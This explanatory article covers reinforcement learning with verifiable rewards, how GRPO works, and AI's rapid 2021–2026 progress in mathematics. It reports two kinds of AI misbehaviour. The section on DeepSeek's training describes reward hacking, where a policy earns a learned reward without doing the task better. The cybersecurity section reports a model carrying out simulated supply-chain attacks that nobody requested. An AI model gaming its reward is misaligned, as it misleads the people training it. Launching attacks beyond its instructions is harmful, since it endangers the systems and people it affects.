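# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and why AI advanced fastest in mathematics

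## How far did AI get in mathematics, and how did other subjects compare?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare an answer with the right one using almost no computation. Between 2021 and 2026, while AI companies were adopting RLVR, their models went from failing grade-school word problems to proving conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. People still disagree about how much of that progress RLVR explains and whether other subjects can expect the same.

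A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal of mathematics from textbooks and web pages but only continues text. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further, much of it with RLVR, and that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, often going back to correct them, before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them.

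### School exams and competitions

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI trained a model on thousands of arithmetic word problems and compared it with children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model scored 55%, according to the newspaper Mint, which delighted the researchers. Two years later the company's top model easily passed the same test and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It still did badly on high-school competition problems, scoring 23% on the hardest of them in mid-2023. By the end of 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 95% on those hardest problems.

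That last jump falls in the months when OpenAI moved to reasoning models. The timing alone proves little, since the companies were also improving everything else about their models. Results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, are stronger evidence. Language models without reasoning training usually solved under 30% of its problems, while the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 mostly solved between 50% and 80%. The reasoning models also cost 10 to 74 times as much to run on the exam, because they write much more before answering. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was one of nine entrants out of 8,586 with a perfect AIME score in his last year of school, and Mint reports that OpenAI's models have since matched him.

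The International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school students of each country, is harder to mark because its six problems call for written proofs. Each problem is worth seven points. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

By then Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had built FrontierMath, a benchmark meant to stay difficult after models had mastered school mathematics. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of 50 research-level problems. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from one another.

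The two figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and its corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), has 43 problems in the top tier. Errors in the test probably caused some of the early failures. But even if, implausibly, the 2025 models had answered every faulty problem correctly, at that error rate they would still have scored below half.

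### Open problems

Open problems, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answer, so solving one counts as research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first somewhat famous case to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August, Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a related partial result, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of the request. Howlett reported the failure in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, but about three months later Anthropic's AI did resolve the hypothesis.

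OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on 8 September 2026. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before the paper appeared. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's proof concludes that it can. Roughly 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together for 88 hours, according to company figures reported in Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*.

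Mathematicians' acceptance of the result is less clear than the early coverage suggested. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the problem as solved, while Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, was more careful a day later. The proof concerns a fluid under a smooth external force. The prize rules allow this version, but some mathematicians think it avoids the question most of them had in mind. In October researchers also found places where the written proof and its computer-checked counterpart do not fully match, though nobody has shown the result to be wrong. The Hindustan Times column that reports this adds that the Clay Institute had not yet ruled.

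On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming the stronger result that the fluid breaks down without any outside force. If the proof holds, the objection about the outside force no longer matters for the prize problem. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* went to press, so this result is for now less secure than the earlier one.

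An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The European Mathematical Society (2026) complained that mathematicians outside the company had no access to the model.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers. According to the Hindustan Times, they fall into 372 groups of results, and the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. If each group represents roughly one problem, the model succeeded on fewer than one in ten. Understanding AI gives a different total, 706 significant results. By mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers and revised 14. That is a small share, but only ten days had passed, and specialists will need years to go through the rest.

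Some of that month's results concerned named problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than a decade, told Mint that a colleague thought she was joking when she suggested in August that AI might one day settle it. OpenAI's papers two months later included a solution. The most closely examined result of the autumn may be the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through that proof when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and the magazine's editors contrast it in this respect with other recent AI proofs.

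The companies choose what to try and what to publish, which weakens all of these announcements as evidence. The First Proof project partly avoids this problem. It gives AI systems unpublished research problems, so the solutions can't be in their training data, and has expert mathematicians grade the answers. The best systems solved a few in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June and nine out of ten in October, according to the Hindustan Times column. Ten problems are a small sample, but the trend is consistent with the companies' announcements.

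### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at points with real part 1/2, apart from a known series of zeros at the negative even integers. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread along the number line, and mathematicians have proved many other results by assuming the hypothesis is true.

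On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that he worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler case that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he said, and supplied key steps, some of them in parts of number theory where he admits he is no expert.

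Few people had expected it so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong track records had given AI a 10% chance of solving any further Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof after several independent checks. The number theorist Rubinstein reported the same result from his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His checks also passed a version that Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic had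 cut to about 76,000 lines by 25 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a machine check is as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. James Maynard of Oxford, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, said he was 98 or 99% certain.

So mathematicians have good reason to think the proof correct. They do not yet understand it. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, a working draft of 265 pages, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical language and proves none of them outright. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note that shows why the hypothesis follows from a certain inequality about prime numbers, but for the inequality itself, the hard part, she relies on the Lean code. (Reports of a plain-language version of 250,000 pages go back to Alpöge himself.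 He later called the number a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000.)

By about 1 December, nobody had documented a fundamental error or completed an independent human review, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. No journal had published a full account. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and its president told the BBC that the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians are also reading a rival draft of some 900 pages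 by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI.

Many mathematicians are more troubled by the missing understanding than by the missing prize. Tao has written of "proof indigestion", in which results arrive faster than people can absorb them, and 25 Fields Medal winners declared in September that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Their complaint is about what the proofs are good for, so it does not weaken the feat as evidence of what the systems can do.

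### Software, security and expert questions

Models improved in other subjects too, but ranking the subjects by their percentage scores is misleading, as one model's results on four tests show. The scores below are for the highest setting of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. They don't show what current models can do.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | o3-mini |
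| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Solve competition problems in school mathematics | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in open-source software | 49.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text-only questions) | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 13% |

The gap in the last column between o3-mini's 87.3% in mathematics and its 13% on Humanity's Last Exam mostly reflects how hard the questions were. The exam includes mathematics too, and its questions were chosen so that the models of the day would fail them. The two scores therefore don't show that o3-mini was almost seven times as good at mathematics as at expert knowledge. The exam score also doubled within weeks that winter, when a research tool that OpenAI had built on o3, the larger model, reached 26.6%.

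A percentage point also represents different things on different benchmarks. On the AIME, an answer is correct if it matches the right number. On SWE-bench Verified, a program runs the repaired software through a set of tests. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, a script checks the state of a desktop computer after the model attempts a task such as editing a spreadsheet. Nobody knows how to equate a gain on one of these benchmarks with a gain on another. Scores also depend on the settings used. OpenAI found that letting o3-mini reason for longer typically raised its accuracy by 10 to 30% on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so two companies can get quite different scores from equally able models.

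Benchmarks contain mistakes in software as well as in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to the news site The Decoder (*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The 138 are a little over a quarter of the benchmark, so about one in six of all its problems could have tests that reject a correct solution. A model that stalls above 80% may have run out of fair problems, so its plateau doesn't show whether software engineering is harder for AI than algebra.

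A fairer measure of speed uses a scale with no 100% ceiling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR's May 2026 chart shows at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably. METR also lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. Even with that correction, the tasks within reach became more than ten times as long in little over a year, which is fast even by the standard of mathematics.

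Cybersecurity has moved at a similar pace, though the evidence is patchier. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" on its own cyber-risk scale in February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model in September, in *Path to Astra*. Outside OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models in simulated computer networks. With OpenAI's safeguards switched off, Astra carried out a complete software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Because nobody had asked for the attack, the figure reflects both what the model can do and what it is inclined to do, and it probably understates the ability.

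The record in the sciences is more uneven. Alyssa Goodman, an astronomer at Harvard, had spent years trying to separate the movement of a galaxy's spiral arms from everything else in her measurements, and ChatGPT found a way to do it within minutes. Her colleague Cecilia Garraffo gave several AI systems a hard problem about a spinning black hole. Claude produced an impressive-looking paper, but close reading showed that it repackaged existing ideas, and Garraffo needed her own expertise to see what was missing. Both stories come from the Hindustan Times column, and two anecdotes are not enough to establish a trend.

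It is fair to say that AI advanced fastest in mathematics if progress is measured by new research results that specialists recognise as important. No other subject covered here had a series of results to match the one that began with the unit distance conjecture in May and reached the Riemann hypothesis in November. The claim is weaker on broader measures, because software and security moved so quickly that no existing measure shows mathematics clearly ahead of them. Part of the lead also reflects how visible progress in mathematics is. Mathematics, unlike programming, has public lists of famous unsolved problems, some with prizes attached, and AI companies have deliberately targeted them. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium problems, and that OpenAI says it did so after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

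The usual explanation for AI's lead in mathematics is that answers can be checked. According to Mint, they are either right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. If that is the reason, AI should also advance quickly in other subjects where answers can be checked, which would fit its rapid progress in software, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. The day after the Riemann announcement, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI instead raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Which view is closer to the truth depends on what a model learns when its only feedback on an attempt is whether it was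 right or wrong.

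## How does a model learn from being told only whether it was right?

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which each try receives a number called the reward. In a language model, the training changes the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Outputs are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attempt, or "rollout" in research papers, is one complete solution sampled from the policy. In RLVR the reward comes from a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or scores attempts without a person judging each one. For a mathematics problem, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

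The older way to teach a model to solve problems is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to reproduce worked solutions. This gives the model a target for every token, but somebody has to supply the solutions, and the model learns to solve problems the way they did. RLVR needs only the problem and its answer, because the model writes its own solutions and the verifier checks their answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the reasoning model of that name, argues that human solutions can even hold a model back, since people often leave out the parts where they doubted and checked their work.

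However, each attempt teaches the model very little. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the solution, and reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model fails 99 times in 100, a mark carries about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every mark is predictable.

### Preferences and checks

RLVR grew out of an earlier kind of reinforcement learning that uses human preferences. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, on many such comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this approach well known in 2022. The approach suits requests that have no correct answer to compare with, such as writing a polite reminder to a client who pays late.

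But a reward model only estimates people's judgement, and the training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well on the estimate, mistakes included. Guo and colleagues kept reward models out of their training on mathematics, code and logic for this reason. They had found that in long runs a policy tends to find ways of earning the reward without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking. When they later trained for general helpfulness and safety, they did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because more steps risked the same trouble. (The preferences behind their helpfulness score were not human ones either. An earlier DeepSeek model had compared the 66,000 pairs of answers.)

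Lambert, Morrison and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of reward in *Tülu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI. On grade-school word problems, a model trained on the check alone did better than one whose reward also included a reward model's score, which mostly added noise.

The two methods are otherwise similar. Lambert and colleagues kept the objective of preference training, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The penalty still mattered even though the check was exact. When they weakened the penalty and the model drifted further, its average score across all their tests usually fell, so a model could get better at word problems and worse at other things.

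### How the method developed

The OpenAI researchers who compared a model with schoolchildren in 2021 were already using verifiers, though not as rewards. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that researchers still use. They trained one model to write solutions and another to judge whether a solution was correct. At test time the first model wrote many candidates and the second picked the one it ranked highest. This raised the scores considerably but didn't change the first model, so it had to write just as many candidates for the next problem.

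*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) used the judgements to train the solver. It introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. GRPO training took a fairly small model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, from 82.9% to 88.2% accuracy on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward still came from a learned model, but DeepSeek had trained that model on labels from an automatic answer check, so the check influenced the reward indirectly.

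When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the recipe, so outsiders learned how such training works mainly from open projects. The name RLVR comes from one of these, *Tülu 3*, published in November 2024. *Tülu 3* describes the method as a simplified form of existing ones in which models learn from their own correct solutions. Lambert and colleagues applied it more broadly. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, including instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and made the method the last stage in building a general-purpose assistant.

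Their gains were modest. The smallest Tülu model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the largest gained 7.4 points on MATH. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported a gain of more than 60 points on a much harder competition. Following a single training step helps explain how one principle can give such different results.

### One step of GRPO

Suppose the problem has the answer 204. The policy writes a group of G attempts at it, say eight. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. The verifier gives a 1 to each attempt that ends in 204 and a 0 to the rest. The program then computes an advantage for every attempt, which measures how much better it did than the group as a whole:

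advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of the eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or +1.29, and a wrong one gets −0.77. In general, if a share *m* of the group is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − *m*)/*m*) and each wrong one gets −√(*m*/(1 − *m*)), so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when fewer attempts succeed.

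| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, where all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero.

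Next the training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit called clipping keeps any one adjustment small. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, let A be the advantage, and let ε be a small number such as 0.2. For each token, the training tries to increase

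min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε counts as the nearest end of the range. Take a token that had a probability of 10%. If it belongs to a correct attempt, the expression grows as its probability rises to 12% and then stays flat, so there is no further reason to raise it. In a wrong attempt the incentive to lower it disappears at 8%. The limit isn't a wall, because changes made for the sake of other tokens can still carry a probability past it.

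Clipping is useful because developers make several updates from one batch of attempts. In DeepSeek's training, the model wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, and the program split them into 16 portions and made one update with each. By the sixteenth update, the policy was slightly different from the one that had written the attempts. Developers find how tight the limit should be by trial. For one stage of R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before the limit applies and removes the lower limit. They found that a low value kept too many tokens from contributing to the updates, while a high one risked making training unstable.

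Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO replaced, clips in the same way but estimates the advantage differently. It trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward from an unfinished attempt. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Its predictions also get harder as solutions get longer, because a reasoning model may later contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a value model, so training takes fewer computing resources, but the evidence that the model learns better is weak. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

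GRPO was still the standard choice in 2026, when *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) called it the predominant way of doing RLVR. The version used in that paper includes later improvements, among them a correction for attempts that an older policy generated and a clipping range with different upper and lower limits. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), written partly at ByteDance, lets a token's probability rise by 28% but fall by only 20%. It also names two alternatives to GRPO, RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, and REINFORCE++, which likewise needs no value model. These are published methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic may train their models quite differently.

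### Problems the model almost never solves

A model can learn from a group of G attempts at a problem only if some succeed and others fail, so whether it learns depends on the problem's difficulty. If the model solves the problem with probability *p* on each attempt, all G attempts succeed with probability *p*^G and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G. The probability of a mixed group is therefore 1 − *p*^G − (1 − *p*)^G.

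| Chance of solving the problem on one attempt | Mixed group, G = 8 | Mixed group, G = 16 | Mixed group, G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a 1% success rate, the model learns nothing from about 12 of every 13 groups of eight attempts, though it has to generate eight full solutions for each group. Larger groups make it more likely that the model will learn something from a given hard problem, and *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. But they don't reduce the average number of attempts needed to get a correct solution. Sixty-four attempts contain 0.64 correct ones on average, whether they are all on one problem or spread over eight equally hard ones. If the model can't solve a problem at all, a larger group doesn't help.

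So RLVR works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems some of the time. The experiments with Tülu suggest that a stronger starting model also keeps an advantage after training. Lambert and colleagues trained a weaker and a stronger version of the same model until both earned the same reward on the training problems, and the one that started stronger usually still did better on problems it had not seen.

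Developers also need problems of varying difficulty. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as useless as one it solves 1% of the time. As training goes on, problems that were useful become too easy, and with luck the model starts solving some of the harder ones often enough to learn from them instead. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, which gave the model something to learn from at each stage.

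Another remedy is to help the model at first and then take the help away. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tried this with Q, a programming language for financial databases that is so rare in public code that models know little of it. Their starting model solved none of the test problems, even after extra pretraining on Q. At the start of reinforcement learning, they put two solved examples before half the problems, then gradually reduced that share to zero.

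Ordinary GRPO raised the model's score to 5.0%, and the version with examples raised it to 26.3%. Showing the examples to the untrained model raised its score only to 0.4%, so they helped mainly by making success possible during training. The reward included partial credit for each test that a program passed, so a program could earn some reward without fully solving the problem. Without the examples, the model learned to write valid Q, which rose from 3.1% to 89.1% of its outputs, but it seldom solved the problem.

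The same trick gave mixed results elsewhere. Agashe and colleagues tested it on five kinds of puzzle. With GRPO, it helped on all five, by 1 to 22 percentage points. With RLOO, it produced large gains on three and worse results on the other two. Chen and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to break problems into simpler sub-questions, then use these as hints when a group's average reward is too low. The solutions reached with hints were not always rigorous, because the model sometimes skipped cases that the hints did not mention.

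### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest public test of RLVR by itself is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek built while developing R1. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model saw no example solutions after pretraining. They instructed it only to reason before answering and to put each part between its own markers.

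The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the markers properly. Neither depended on how the model reasoned. For mathematics, the grading program compared the final answer with a reference, and for code, it ran the submitted code on test cases. DeepSeek's training data also included multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, but left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

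At each step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over the run's 10,400 steps. If each verdict is a single bit, all the feedback the model received on correctness would fit into less than 700 kilobytes.

During the training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most frequent answer, it reached 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human contestant's. Because the base model stayed the same and the developers added no solutions, the reinforcement learning must have caused the rise. The rise doesn't show whether the training created new ability or brought out ability the base model already had.

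The attempts also became much longer. The model increasingly went back over its own steps and tried other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek did not reward any of this directly. Attempts that included checking probably reached the right answer more often, so training made checking more common. At first, DeepSeek cut attempts off at 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the limit after 8,200 steps, both the length of the attempts and the accuracy jumped.

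This probably explains part of the contrast with Tülu 3, whose mid-sized model could write only 2,048 tokens per attempt. The two projects also differed in their base models, the difficulty of their problems and the length of training, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The comparison does show that a right-or-wrong reward is not enough by itself, because the model also needs enough tokens to use the behaviour that the reward favours.

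Guo and colleagues also qualify the claim that the model was given "no example solutions". They acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore already seen plenty of step-by-step reasoning, which fits its starting score of 15.6% on AIME. If it had solved every training problem at that rate, 93% of groups of 16 answers would have contained both successes and failures. Some problems were far harder and others easier, but a model with that starting score still has many mixed groups to learn from.

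The model might simply have seen the 2024 problems during pretraining. To check, DeepSeek tested R1, the finished model, on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional assistant built on the same base model, solved 22% of the 2025 problems. V3 isn't a perfect control, because it had gone through fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning of its own, but memorised answers can't account for a gap of that size on a new exam.

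R1-Zero was a poor product. It switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, and it scored 46.6% on an instruction-following test, below the 58.6% of its own base model. Rewarding only right answers does not train a model to write readably or follow instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and then alternated between reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning. The first version after the readable examples scored only 59.0% on the AIME. Further training brought this back to 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero, so the extra stages mainly made the model more readable and better at following instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later edition covers R1, explains the order of the stages by arguing that training on preferences is workable only once training with exact checks has made the reasoning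 solid.

### One mark for a long solution

R1 wrote an average of nearly 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model makes a blunder but later notices and repairs it, the training reinforces the blunder along with the repair. The training also discourages every step of a solution that is flawless until a slip in the last line. The difficulty of working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

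The method works anyway because the errors partly cancel over many attempts. In the earlier group of three correct attempts and five wrong ones, an opening step that all eight share gets +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, which adds up to zero. A mistake that occurs in one correct attempt and three wrong ones gets a total of about −1.03, so the training discourages it overall. But a mistake that occurs only in one correct attempt gets +1.29, and the model needs more attempts at this or similar problems to unlearn it, which is one reason the training takes millions of attempts. These sums are approximate, since the same words in different places are not quite the same choice for the model.

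An obvious improvement is to use a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning, instead of an outcome reward, which scores only the result. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two on a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. For the process reward, a second model scored every step, and the scores were adjusted for the group's average. Each token's advantage was the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and later ones. The process reward gave better results on both benchmarks.

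Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a larger difference with an even smaller model, of half a billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, which includes worked solutions, so they could reward each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution and penalize writing far too many steps. The model got 63.7% of final answers correct with this process reward and 53.8% with the outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. Mixtures of the two fell in between, except that a mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward did worse than either alone, at 49.3%.

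Surprisingly, rewarding the steps produced more right answers than rewarding right answers. The likely reason is that a weak model often fails every attempt at a problem, and Palandye and colleagues used groups of only five attempts. When every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but a process reward can still score a nearly correct attempt above a hopeless one.

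The evidence that the process reward improved the reasoning itself is much weaker. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% with the outcome reward and 56% before any training. They were also further from the reference length. These results conflict with the paper's abstract, which claims more valid steps and solutions closer to the proper length. The model had learned to produce many calculations that matched the reference, some of them in self-contradictory arguments. A reward with nine parts process to one part outcome did best on logical form, at 60%, but with so few questions that is only two more well-formed solutions than the untrained model produced. According to Palandye and colleagues, a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues favoured process rewards more clearly, finding that they substantially reduced reasoning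 errors.

DeepSeek dropped process rewards for R1-Zero a year after its own experiments had favoured them. Both of the favourable comparisons described here, however, used small models and short solutions. *DeepSeekMath* allowed at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, and GSM8K problems take between two and eleven steps, few enough for someone to write down the right ones. A hard competition problem may have several good routes, and a false start can be a useful part of the search. A program can't match such steps against a reference, so the developers need a learned model to judge them. Guo and colleagues decided against one because it invites reward hacking and retraining it takes a lot of resources. The human labels used to train such a model can also be unreliable. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully prepared collection of step-by-step judgements, are wrong.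 An outcome reward is crude, but it is rarely wrong if the reference answer is right.

Researchers have recently tried to give models detailed feedback without a separate judge. In the method of Shi and colleagues, one copy of the model is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The copy then uses that reasoning to predict each next token of an attempt that the ordinary model made unaided, and training moves the ordinary model's predictions towards the copy's. Every token gets its own correction, and the model can learn even from problems it failed on every attempt.

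The tests covered science questions and the use of software tools, not mathematics. After one hour of training, the method led GRPO by 26 percentage points in chemistry, 25 in biology, and about 3 or 4 in physics, materials science and tool use. After ten hours, the lead had shrunk to 9 points in chemistry and less than 3 everywhere else. On these tasks, richer feedback mostly helped the model reach similar scores sooner.

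## How does a machine check a mathematical answer or proof?

GRPO uses the verifier's marks without checking them, so a wrong mark trains the model as strongly as a correct one. In mathematics, a verifier can compare the final answer with a known one, grade a written proof with a language model, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Comparing answers takes almost no computation but ignores the reasoning. Language models can grade ordinary proofs, but this takes much more computation and their errors are hard to predict. A formal check almost never accepts an invalid proof, but somebody must first write the proof in a form a program can read.

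### Matching the final answer

Developers usually instruct the model to write its result inside a box, a standard feature of mathematical typesetting. The matching program finds the last box, removes details that don't matter, such as spaces, and compares the rest with the reference answer. Equal answers can still look different, as 1/√2 and √2/2 do, so a better program treats the two answers as algebraic expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. The whole check typically takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

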